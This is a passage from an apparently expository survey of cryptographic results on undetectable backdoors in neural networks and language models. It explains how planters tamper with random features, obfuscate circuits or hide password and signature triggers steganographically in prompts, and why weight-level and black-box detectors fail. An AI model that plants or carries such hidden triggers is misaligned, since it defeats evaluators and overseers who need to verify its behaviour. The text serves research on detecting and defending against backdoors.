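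*Hair-Trigger Alignment* applies the idea to language models and proves that black-box evaluation of a fixed model cannot guarantee that the model will still be aligned after an update. This is because large networks are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to compute a given function, so many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes a model after testing it therefore has to test it again. The persistent networks of Goldwasser and colleagues are the opposite extreme, since gradient descent does not change them at all.

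## Does reading the model's weights help?

Someone who reads the weights can see the signature backdoor's checking circuit and remove it. But they cannot forge the signature that triggers the backdoor, so they cannot show anyone an input on which the model misbehaves.

Hiding the circuit as well is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a signature scheme based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) whose check fits into four layers of a neural network, so adding it to a network with at least four layers doesn't make the network deeper. They expect the result to look more natural than a general-purpose circuit, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. A proof would need a precise description of what honest weights look like, which nobody has for most training methods. The existing proofs cover backdoors placed where the honest distribution is known exactly,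 such as in the random numbers that a trainer draws before training starts.

### Tampering with the random numbers

Some networks train only their last layer. The first layer computes a large number of random features of the input and never changes, and training only decides how to combine them. In a popular version called random Fourier features, each feature of an input x is

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

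Here g is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, b is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries of g and x and adding the results. The classifier answers yes or no depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the features.

In the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues built for these networks, the planter changes only how g is drawn. The planter picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5. Adding s to an input then shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which flips each feature's sign. The weighted sum and the answer therefore change sign too, whatever weights training has chosen. Because the flip is only approximate, the theorem also assumes that the weighted sum is never too close to zero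 on valid inputs.

The tampered draws lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to s, so cryptographers call them Gaussian pancakes. Telling them from ordinary normal draws is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem, which is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. Under that assumption, no feasible evaluator can distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones, even with the full weights and the training data. This is because the honest and backdoored procedures run the same efficient program after the trainer has drawn the g's. If an evaluator could tell the networks apart, one could test draws of unknown origin for tampering by training a network on them and running the evaluator on it.

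Many backdoor detectors look for a direction in which the data have unusually high variance. Pancakes have almost the same variance in every direction, so these detectors have little to find. An evaluator who knew s could immediately expose the backdoor by computing ⟨g, s⟩ for a few features, but this is again a test that contains the answer.

The planter can limit the change to a few entries of an input by hiding the pancakes in only k entries and drawing the rest honestly. The key s then has k nonzero entries and a length of 2√k. For an image with a million entries and k = 1,000, the key changes a thousand entries and has a length of about 63. A smaller k makes the change less conspicuous but weakens the key's protection, because k is also the dimension of the lattice problem that protects it. Unlike signatures, this key is easy to copy, because subtracting an original input from its altered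 version gives s.

Goldwasser and colleagues also sketch a proof for a network whose features are ReLU(⟨g, x⟩), where g is a weight vector, x is the input, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers yes if the average feature exceeds a threshold. This time the planter gives the weight vectors slightly more variance in one secret direction that involves only a few entries. Moving an input in that direction makes the features larger on average, which can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse.

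Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). It is hard if, as conjectured, no efficient algorithm can find a moderately large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. When there are as many features as input entries, chance alone produces a direction with about four times the average variance, so a planted direction with 1.5 times the average does not stand out.

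### Keys that give no power

A hidden backdoor is of little use if outsiders can do the same damage without the key. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore introduce backdoor strength, which compares what the key-holder can do with the best an efficient outsider can do. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder a power nobody else has. They report that the Fourier backdoor has a strength below one, an observation they credit to Christ and Gunn.

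An outsider can usually flip the classifier's answer in a handful of attempts by adding random noise of total length one to an input. Averaged over the noise, each cosine shrinks to about e^(−2π²) of its original value, or roughly three billionths, and the weighted sum shrinks by the same factor, whatever the weights are. So across different draws of the noise, the sum either takes both signs or stays so close to zero that the classifier has almost no margin left. The key-holder has to move the input much further, by 2√k, which is 20 even if k is only 100. The planter can't choose a shorter key, because the hardness theorem behind the construction requires that length.

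The noise calculation also weakens a worrying implication of the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, that a planted network can look robust even though every input has an adversarial example nearby. No Fourier network of this form is robust at the distances the key requires, so this construction cannot turn a robust network into a secretly fragile one.

The ReLU backdoor is barely stronger. In an honest network of this kind, the average feature is about 0.4 times the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by 20% by making the input 20% longer, which is a change of length 0.2 if inputs have length one. With a planted variance of 1.5, a key-holder who moves in the secret direction needs a change of length 0.54 for the same effect. The key helps only if the key-holder and outsiders may each change just a few entries of the input, and even then an outsider needs a change of only about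 0.66.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Aaronson says that Gunn, Christ and Vafa had recently pointed out technical issues with the 2022 paper, and that further work is needed to clarify the situation. He doesn't list the issues. The low strength is probably one of them, since Christ and Gunn noticed it and Vafa co-wrote the paper that reports it. Low strength doesn't invalidate the indistinguishability proof, so the planted networks still look honest, but the planter gains nothing from them.

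Lecture notes by Choi and Wu adapt the Fourier construction to a different purpose by making ⟨g, s⟩ close to a whole number instead of a half-integer. Adding s then leaves every feature unchanged, so the distant inputs x and x + s collide. The hardness assumption covers this version equally well. Such a collision is much more unusual than two inputs that get the same answer from a yes-or-no classifier, which anyone can find. The strongest white-box theorem so far concerns collisions in which distant inputs agree on every feature.

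### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) presents a much more powerful backdoor by changing what counts as an honest model. It assumes that developers obfuscate every model before releasing it. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no feasible algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. The honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The planter does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

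The backdoor reads two short strings from the least significant bits of the input. One must be a password p for which G(p) = v, where G is a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its input and v is a string written into the circuit. The other must be a valid signature on the rest of the input. If both checks succeed, the circuit runs a second program chosen by whoever planted the backdoor.

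The proof that no feasible evaluator can detect this backdoor uses an intermediate model that nobody would build. Suppose passwords have 128 bits, and v is replaced with 256 random bits. No feasible evaluator notices the replacement, because the outputs of G look random. But G has at most 2^128 outputs among 2^256 strings, so with probability at least 1 − 2^(−128) no password fits the random v. The backdoor can then never open, and the circuit computes the same function as the honest one. Once the honest circuit has been padded to the same size, the obfuscator's guarantee applies, and no feasible evaluator can tell the two apart. Since no feasible evaluator can distinguish the intermediate model from either the planted model or the honest one, none can distinguish those two from each other.

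Kalavasis and colleagues give two reasons why a hard logic puzzle could not replace the generator. An evaluator might already have the solution to any fixed puzzle. The usual assumption about such puzzles is also only that no efficient method solves all of them, so a typical one could still be easy. The signature makes the triggers non-replicable, as in the black-box construction.

Text has no least significant bits, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent-looking one. The key-holder writes a prompt whose wording secretly encodes the password and the signature, and the system then answers with a malicious model instead of the honest one. This gives the key-holder far more control than flipping a yes to a no. Of these theorems, this one is the closest to the chat assistant with a secret password.

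This requires obfuscating the honest models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to do this, since weights can reveal trade secrets and personal information from the training data. But an obfuscated network stands out from networks released in the usual way. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscating the signature check and concluded that the obfuscator's guarantee is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable. This is consistent with the result of Kalavasis and colleagues, because the two papers compare the backdoored model with different honest models. Bogdanov and colleagues add that current obfuscators are far too slow for practical use. An evaluator who insists on seeing the weights in order to understand a model would have good reason to reject an obfuscated one, whether or not it has a backdoor.

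### Colliding inputs in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and still allow many trained layers. They require three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. The entries of A are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they can neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor.
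- Inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range, like the brightness values of an image.

Random compression of this kind is a standard way to reduce the size of data while roughly preserving distances. The requirement on the later layers is stricter. It rules out ordinary ReLU units, which map negative numbers to zero, but allows the "leaky" version, which multiplies them by a small slope such as 0.01. It also rules out later layers that compress, so a classifier with ten output categories would usually not qualify, but a network that turns images into long lists of numbers for comparison can qualify.

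To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector z with n entries, each +1 or −1. Without a backdoor, ⟨a, z⟩ is typically around √n in size for a row a of the matrix A. The trainer instead draws every row so that ⟨a, z⟩ is about 2^(n/m) times smaller. Az is then almost zero, so A(x + z) is almost equal to Ax for every input x. The later layers therefore receive nearly the same values for x + z as for x, and their outputs cannot differ much. The rest of the training procedure stays the same.

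The tampering only makes the first layer nearly insensitive to one direction, z, so the key gives the planter colliding inputs but not arbitrary behaviour. The planter can make the network treat x + z like x, but cannot choose what the network does with x. The planter also cannot make any two chosen pictures collide, because the two must differ by a multiple of z. In an image, adding z changes every pixel by one brightness level, which nobody would notice, while adding 50 times z produces visible noise that still barely affects the network. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use such pairs to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. They also describe an earlier attack on face-recognition networks that makes two chosen people indistinguishable. That attack is much more useful to an attacker, but it comes with no proof that a general test can't detect it.

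Strength here compares how close the two outputs are. It is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of inputs, divided by the largest distance that the key-holder ever gets. Under a standard lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm that sees A can find a nonzero vector of small whole numbers that A shrinks nearly as much as it shrinks z. Since the later layers can't shrink distances much either, an outsider who found two very close outputs would also have found such a vector. For a network with d layers, the strength is at least of order

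a^d × 2^(n/m) / (√n × m^(1/2+ε) × γ^(d−1)),

where a is the slope of the leaky units, ε is any positive constant, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer may stretch different directions.

Bogdanov and colleagues give an example in which m is the square root of n and d is the fourth root of n. For inputs with a million entries, m is 1,000 and there are about 32 layers. Suppose the slope is 0.01, ε is 1/2, and each later layer stretches some directions up to 1,024 times as much as others.

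| Contribution | Size |
|---|---|
| Compression, 2^(n/m) | 2^1000 |
| Leaky units, 0.01^32 | about 2^(−213) |
| Uneven stretching, 1/1,024^31 | 2^(−310) |
| Remaining factors, 1/(√n × m) | about 2^(−20) |
| Strength, up to a constant factor | about 2^457 |

The other terms cancel more than half of the exponent, but the key-holder's pairs are still closer together than any pair an efficient outsider could find, by a factor with well over a hundred digits.

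### Honest models have the same collisions

An honestly drawn matrix also maps some vectors of +1s and −1s close to zero. There are 2^n vectors of +1s and −1s. For any one of them, each row has a chance of roughly 2^(−n/m) of giving an inner product as small as the planter's, so all m rows do so with a chance of roughly 2^(−n). The expected number of suitable vectors is the product of 2^n and this chance, so the exponential factors cancel and the constants determine the result. If the planter allows inner products up to 2 × 2^(−n/m) × √n, an honest matrix in the example has about 10^203 suitable vectors on average. Nobody knows how to find one. The planter's only advantage is knowing one, because the planter chose it before drawing the matrix.

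The planter starts with a random z and then draws a matrix that suits it, so a matrix with twice the average number of suitable vectors comes up twice as often as it would under honest sampling. If all matrices had the same number of suitable vectors, planting would produce exactly the honest distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability by showing that the number varies little from matrix to matrix, so the planted distribution is close to the honest one.

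The collision backdoor is statistically undetectable, whereas the earlier Fourier, ReLU and obfuscated backdoors are only computationally undetectable. An evaluator with unlimited time could find the earlier ones, for example by trying every possible key. For the collision backdoor, even a test with unlimited time has an advantage no larger than the total variation distance between planted and honest models, which is of order √(m/n) up to logarithmic factors. Such an evaluator would find suitable vectors in both the planted matrix and the honest one.

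The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of the matrix's entries. In the example, an honest matrix has a billion entries with an average square of one, so the expected total is 1,000,000,000. Each planted row has almost no component along z, which lowers its expected total by one, so the planted matrix's expected total is 999,999,000. The standard deviation is about 45,000 for both. The test is nearly useless on a single model, with an advantage of about 0.9 percentage points. But an evaluator with about 22,000 models from one source could tell with 95% reliability whether the source plants backdoors.

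Strictly speaking, the construction therefore fails Definition 1, which requires the advantage to be negligible. Larger inputs help only slowly, because halving the distance takes four times as much compression.

Planted models do much better under Definition 2, which asks whether a single model passes every sufficiently short test that rarely rejects benign models. A lemma in the proof implies that a test which rejects honest models with probability 2^(−k) rejects planted ones with probability at most about 2^(−k/2). For tests of up to 40 bits and k = 120, the union bound gives at most about 2^41 × 2^(−60) = 2^(−19), so at most about one planted model in 500,000 fails even one of these tests. This holds however long the tests run and relies on no unproved assumption. However, if colliding inputs count as triggers, honest models also satisfy Definition 2, so whether an individual network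 of this type is backdoored depends more on what its trainer knows than on its weights.

The planter can prove that knowledge by revealing z, since nobody else could feasibly have found such a vector. Bogdanov and colleagues propose this as a way to establish who trained a model. Anyone can check the claim by querying the model at the all-zero input and at z and seeing whether the outputs are unusually close. One leaked pair of colliding inputs would therefore give an evaluator strong evidence of planting, although the weights alone would have given almost none. Aaronson suggests another benign use of undetectable backdoors, a secret shutdown instruction that a dangerous model could not discover by examining its own weights.

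### From the theorem to real networks

The statistical guarantee assumes that trainers use truly random numbers. If they generate the numbers from a short seed, as they normally would, the guarantee holds only against feasible evaluators, because an evaluator with unlimited time could try every seed.

Small networks are a bigger problem. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on 28 × 28 images of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. Here 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the formula divides it by more than 400, so the theorem does not guarantee that the key gives any power. The distance bound is of order 0.57, too large to give much assurance that the backdoor is undetectable. In the demonstration, the network placed a boot with the planted noise much closer to the original picture than to another boot. Bogdanov and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and leave the precise statistical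 distance for such settings to future work.

In separate experiments they planted much stronger collisions in single-layer networks with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. The planted vector gave outputs of length around 10^(−10), while the best vector that three search algorithms found gave 0.03 for m = 10, 0.09 for m = 20 and 0.13 for m = 30. A fourth algorithm, which looks for short vectors in lattices, can recover the key if the planter makes the collisions too close.

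Collisions this strong almost never occur in untampered matrices of that size, so finding one by exhaustive search would prove tampering. The statistical guarantee does not cover these matrices. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that these matrices are still computationally undetectable, but leave the question open. They checked that each row of one planted matrix passed a standard test for normality. This is weak evidence, because such a test does not check the direction involved in the tampering.

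Other researchers have studied more realistic networks, but with weaker guarantees. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Choudhary and co-authors uses sparse PCA to plant computationally undetectable backdoors in image classifiers that have already been trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, from the same year, works with the internal representations of modern classifiers and reports that its backdoor survives several post-training defences.

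The table compares the main constructions when the evaluator has the weights. Definition 3 concerns whether a trigger is hard to find. A "yes" in the table depends on the stated assumption unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Construction and assumption | Planted models look honest (Definition 1) | A single model passes all tests within limits (Definition 2) | High trigger cost (Definition 3) | What the key gives |
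|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues); one-way functions | No, the check is visible | No | Yes, for inputs where the planted and original models differ | Any chosen output, with triggers that nobody can copy |
| Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues); continuous learning with errors | Yes | Yes, for nearly all planted models if the key is long enough | No, random noise also flips answers | Flipped answers, which outsiders can get more cheaply |
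| One-layer ReLU network (Goldwasser and colleagues); sparse PCA | Yes | Yes, for nearly all planted models if the problem is large enough | No, lengthening the input also works | A no turned into a yes, with little or no advantage over outsiders |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues); obfuscation and one-way functions | Yes, if honest models are obfuscated too | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, for inputs where the planted and original models differ | Any chosen behaviour, with triggers that nobody can copy |
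| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues); lattice problems | Nearly, with an advantage of order √(m/n) | Yes, without any assumption or time limit | Yes for collisions, in honest models too | Colliding inputs only |

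## Which unproved assumptions does undetectability rest on?

Two of the guarantees so far need no unproved assumption: the odd-or-even backdoor is hidden from queries, and the weights of a network with planted collisions are statistically close to honest ones. The others all assume that some problem is infeasible to solve. The weakest of these assumptions is that one-way functions exist, which is equivalent to a statement about K^t, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within t steps.

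### One-way functions and the difficulty of computing K^t

Nearly all n-bit strings have a K^t close to n, so a program that always answers "n" is rarely far off. Liu and Pass consider whether a feasible algorithm can compute K^t exactly on nearly every string. They call K^t mildly hard on average if there is a polynomial p such that every feasible algorithm, even one that makes random choices, fails on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. Their theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, where ε is a positive constant:

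One-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard on average.

To get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t, Liu and Pass define a function that runs programs. Its input is a number ℓ and a string of n + c bits, where c is a constant. The function runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t(n) steps, then outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Suppose an algorithm could invert this function on nearly all of its outputs. Running it on (ℓ, x) for every ℓ up to n + c would then give K^t(x), which is the smallest ℓ for which the algorithm finds a program.

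The inverter works on the outputs of random programs, while x is a uniformly random string, so the argument also has to bound how often the inverter fails on random strings. The function outputs x together with the correct length with probability at least 2^(−(n+c))/(n + c). This is smaller than 2^(−n), the probability of x under coin flips, by a factor of at most 2^c × (n + c). If the inverter fails on a fraction δ of the function's outputs, it therefore fails on at most about 2^c × (n + c) × δ of random strings, which is small when δ is small enough. The function might be hard to invert on only a small fraction of its outputs, but a standard result of Andrew Yao's turns any such function into an ordinary one-way function.

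For the other direction, Liu and Pass start from a pseudorandom generator, which one can build from any one-way function. Its outputs have low K^t, so an algorithm that computed K^t correctly on every string would distinguish them from random strings. An algorithm that makes a few errors might not, because all its errors could fall on the generator's outputs. A generator that stretches 128 bits into a million has so few outputs that an algorithm could be wrong on all of them and still be right on almost all strings. So Liu and Pass construct a generator that adds only about log n bits to its seed and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs make up a large enough fraction of all strings that an algorithm with a low error rate must be right on many of them.

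A similar equivalence holds for ordinary Kolmogorov complexity K, although no program computes K. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam showed that one-way functions exist if and only if approximating K is hard on average for some distribution that a feasible program can sample from. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (Zimand, 2024) gives a short proof of a closely related result. If a feasible program draws x from a distribution D, then K(x) nearly always differs from log 1/D(x) by at most a few multiples of log n. Without one-way functions, a feasible algorithm could estimate D(x) to within a constant factor for nearly all samples, and so approximate K(x). Conversely, if a source outputs pseudorandom bits half the time and coin flips the other half, anyone who could approximate K for that source could tell the two cases apart and so break the pseudorandom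 generator.

By Zimand's own theorem, one-way functions exist if and only if, for some source that a feasible program can sample from, every feasible compressor has more than a 1% chance of producing a program at least c log² n bits longer than the shortest one. Nandakumar and colleagues list several more equivalent conditions, including the average-case failure of symmetry of information, the law that fails for two primes and their product.

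### What an algorithm for K^t would and would not do

If a feasible algorithm could compute K^t on nearly all strings, one-way functions would not exist. Attackers could then forge signatures under any scheme, at least for infinitely many key lengths, so anyone with the weights could find a trigger for the signature backdoor.

Without one-way functions, the Fourier, ReLU and obfuscated backdoors would fail too. Suppose a program flips a coin, runs the honest training procedure on heads and the planting procedure on tails, and outputs the weights. An evaluator who knew both procedures could feasibly work backwards from the weights to a typical set of random choices that would produce them, including the coin flip. This works whenever an evaluator with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of model apart. It would not work for the collision backdoor, whose planted weights have nearly the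 same distribution as honest ones. But without one-way functions, outsiders could find collisions as well, so the planter's key would give no special power.

Running the algorithm on a suspect model's weights would not reveal whether the model has a planted trigger, since honest and planted models can both have low K^t. To find a trigger, the evaluator would have to attack the signature scheme by running the algorithm on many other strings. The theorem also concerns uniformly random strings, and trained weights are not uniformly random.

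A proof that K^t is hard on average would show that some one-way function exists, but the signature scheme in a particular model might still be weak, in which case evaluators could detect that model's deception.

### From one-way functions to obfuscation

One-way functions are the weakest assumption because each of the others, with a qualification for obfuscation, implies that they exist.

| Assumption | Backdoor that needs it | What else it gives | Standing in December 2026 |
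|---|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | Signature check | Private-key encryption, signatures | No general attack |
| Lattice problems are hard | Fourier features; protection of planted collisions | One-way functions, public-key encryption | New attacks on some schemes, none feasible on the main problems |
| Sparse PCA and planted clique are hard | One-layer ReLU network | One-way functions | No polynomial-time attack in the hard range |
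| Indistinguishability obfuscation, with one-way functions | Obfuscated networks | Public-key encryption and much else | No general attack, but far too slow to use |

If one-way functions exist, then NP differs from P, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Anyone can verify a proposed inverse by running the function forwards, so if P equalled NP, inverting the function would be easy. No one knows whether the converse holds. P differs from NP if some problem in NP is hard on some inputs, however rare, but cryptographers need a way to generate hard inputs at random.

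Obfuscation alone does not imply that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a perfect obfuscator would exist, because a feasible algorithm could replace each program with the alphabetically first program of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent programs of the same size would then come out identical. Kalavasis and colleagues assume both obfuscation and one-way functions, which together imply that P differs from NP.

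Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and a proof seems far off. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that researchers have not even shown that some function in NP needs circuits whose size grows faster than the length of the input.

The table lists lattices ahead of sparse PCA and planted clique because cryptographers trust them more. No known proof derives either assumption from the other. Lattice problems support public-key encryption, which lets strangers send each other secrets without first sharing a key, and cryptographers have spent decades attacking them. They still find surprises, as in July 2026, when the lattice signature scheme HAWK lost about half its bits of security, although HAWK uses a different lattice problem from the backdoors.

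The standard planted clique problem hides a group of mutually connected points in a random network, where every other pair of points is connected with probability 1/2. In a network of a million points, the largest such group to arise by chance has fewer than 40 members, so a hidden group of 200 would be far larger. But *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) reports that no known polynomial-time algorithm detects groups much smaller than the square root of the number of points, which is 1,000 here. It also cites proofs that several restricted kinds of algorithm cannot succeed. These proofs are evidence that detection is hard, but another kind of algorithm might still work.

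Planted clique has a weakness that the better lattice problems are not known to share. In a network of n points, an evaluator can search for a small part of the hidden group and extend it in roughly n^(log n) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. That is about 2^397 steps for a million points, but doubling the exponent of 397 would take a network of about 300 million points. Ghosal and colleagues build public-key encryption from planted clique only by adding a second assumption, about solving noisy equations.

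Obfuscation requires the most assumptions. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai built an obfuscator from several better-studied assumptions, one of which a large quantum computer would break. A flaw in any of them would undermine the construction. The obfuscated backdoor also gives its planter the most power, so the strongest conclusion about hidden behaviour in weights depends on the least secure assumptions.

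This ranking doesn't account for how much security each assumption provides. One could assume that breaking a one-way function takes exponential time, not just more than polynomial time. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) says it is unclear whether this stronger assumption is better than assuming ordinary public-key encryption. Exponential security became harder to assume in October 2026.

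### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem has n yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses. Each clause specifies values for up to three variables, and at least one of those variables must have its specified value. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0.

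AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Computational Complexity gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, but very slowly. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

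To invert a function with a 3-SAT algorithm, one writes the function as a circuit of logic gates and gives every gate's output its own variable. An OR gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses, "not a, or c", "not b, or c" and "a, or b, or not c", as in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). Other gates work similarly. Fixing the variables for the circuit's outputs to the desired values gives a 3-SAT problem whose solutions are exactly the inverses.

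If the circuit has s gates, the problem has roughly s variables, so inversion takes 2^(o(s)) steps, where o(s) means a vanishing fraction of s. For a function whose circuit size is proportional to its input length n, this is 2^(o(n)), which is faster than trying all 2^n inputs when n is large enough. No such function can therefore have fully exponential security. This limit applies to some of the one-way functions Oded Goldreich suggested in 2000. Each of their output bits depends on only a few input bits, so their circuits have linear size when the output is about as long as the input.

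With n log n gates, the bound is worse than trying every input. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes the same obstacle for several network problems whose natural encodings need that many variables. The usual way of turning a linear-time program into a circuit also produces about n log n gates, so the bound doesn't help with such programs when they are converted this way. But Computational Complexity reports a separate argument by Bernardo Subercaseaux that gives a similar saving for linear-time programs on multitape Turing machines, a standard model of a computer.

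None of this breaks one-way functions, because they only have to resist polynomial-time attacks and the new running time is still far above any polynomial. One-way functions with linear-size circuits can also still exist. Given a one-way function whose circuit has n² gates, one can add n² extra input bits and copy them unchanged to the output. The circuit size is then proportional to the input length, and inverting the function is as hard as before. But the new input length N is about n², so security of 2^n becomes about 2^(√N) in terms of N.

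### Shorter tests and lower trigger costs

The refutation limits Definition 2, under which a model must pass every sufficiently short test that rarely rejects benign models. The union bound covers tests of l bits only if every such test has an advantage well below 2^(−l). Cryptographers often measure security by the ratio of an attack's running time to its success probability. If the best attack has a ratio of 2^s, a test that runs for t steps succeeds with probability at most t/2^s, so the bound covers tests of up to roughly s − log t bits.

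Before October 2026, one could assume s was a fixed fraction of the secret's length, such as half, even when the check in the model used a linear-size circuit. Now s has to be a fraction that approaches zero as the secret gets longer, so a planter may need a secret somewhat more than twice as long to cover tests twice as long.

Trigger cost, the finder's program length plus the logarithm of its expected running time, changes in the same way. The 3-SAT algorithm is one fixed program, so its length is constant. If a linear-size one-way function protects an n-bit password, the trigger cost for an evaluator with the weights is therefore at most a constant plus a fraction of n that approaches zero as n grows, whereas the trigger cost of guessing is about n.

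The loss may be small. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a 1990 conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which they prove equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any constant ε above 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture. It concerns worst-case inputs, so it does not establish that one-way functions exist. But it leaves open the possibility that some linear-size function takes about 2^(n^0.99) steps to invert, in which case Definition 2 could cover tests of nearly n^0.99 bits.

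For passwords and keys of realistic size, the refutation changes nothing so far. The circuit for AES-128, for example, has roughly 30,000 gates. Even if the hidden constant in the algorithm's best bound were 1, the exponent would be about 9,300, while trying every key takes only 2^128 attempts. The proved constants are much worse. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, extract them from OpenAI's proof for problems with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The guaranteed running time beats trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could write down a problem that large, though a better algorithm or analysis might lower the threshold.

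The security of common elliptic-curve signatures depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, and several groups have used the new methods to derive algorithms that solve it in less than exponential time. Satoru Kanno's (菅野) *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* works through one of these algorithms for P-256, a widely used curve. A single exhaustive step of the algorithm takes far more computation than the best-known older attack, so Kanno sees no reason to change the curve's estimated security of about 128 bits.

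A similar result concerns learning with errors, the lattice problem behind much of post-quantum cryptography. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives a subexponential attack on some structured versions of the problem, which holds if the 3-SAT methods work as stated. ChatGPT wrote the derivation with extensive prompting from Smart. The paper disclaims any practical attack, and the method would start to help only at astronomically large sizes.

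### "Infeasible" has a date

Factoring has changed much more in practice, without any comparable theoretical breakthrough. RSA signatures rely on factoring being hard, and researchers use a series of public challenge numbers to measure how large a product of two primes they can factor. From February 2020 the record was 829 bits. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) reports that Eric Lu broke it on September 3, 2026 by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260. Sixteen days later, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

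Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, meaning breaking it takes about as much work as finding a 74-bit secret key by trial. A standard formula that reproduces this figure gives about 72 bits for the 2020 record, 75 for RSA-896 and 80 for a 1,024-bit key. By this estimate, RSA-896 took six or seven times as much work as the 2020 record, and a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much as RSA-896. Weis said many organisations with fleets of data-centre graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

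Suppose someone planted a signature backdoor in a model in 2021 using an 896-bit RSA key. Anyone who factors the number in the verification key can work out the signing key and produce triggers at will. For more than five years, that factorisation would have been larger than any publicly achieved. By late September 2026, a well-equipped evaluator could have done it, although the model's weights had not changed.

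A polynomial-time definition does not reflect this change, because a factor of six or seven does not affect how running time grows. Trigger cost does reflect it, if one states the evaluator's budget and the year. A trigger with a cost of 75 bits may be hidden in one year and findable in the next, while one with a cost of 128 bits exceeds the same budget by a factor of 2^53. A planter can easily get that margin by using a longer key, unless a new algorithm removes it. Large quantum computers would remove it for RSA at any practical key length, since they could factor in polynomial time.

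## Which defences work when a backdoor cannot be found in advance?

A backdoor does no harm until somebody submits a trigger, and the defender can then judge that one input instead of searching an astronomical number of them. This is easy for the signature backdoor, because a bank that has the weights can check whether a loan application contains a valid signature, even though it could never have produced one itself. It is less clear whether run-time checks work against every backdoor.

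### A game with a random trigger

Christiano and colleagues model run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all networks with a given architecture. The attacker knows the defender's method.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The trigger x* is a random draw from D.
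3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender also gets the function's full description and more inputs from D, and has to decide which case it is.

The order of these steps matters. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit input and 0 on all others. The attacker must choose a function f from this class before seeing the trigger, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on the trigger. The backdoored function f* must differ from f there, so it outputs 1. The defender can therefore win by flagging any input on which the function outputs 1. False alarms are rare because f outputs 1 on a random input with probability only 2^(−n).

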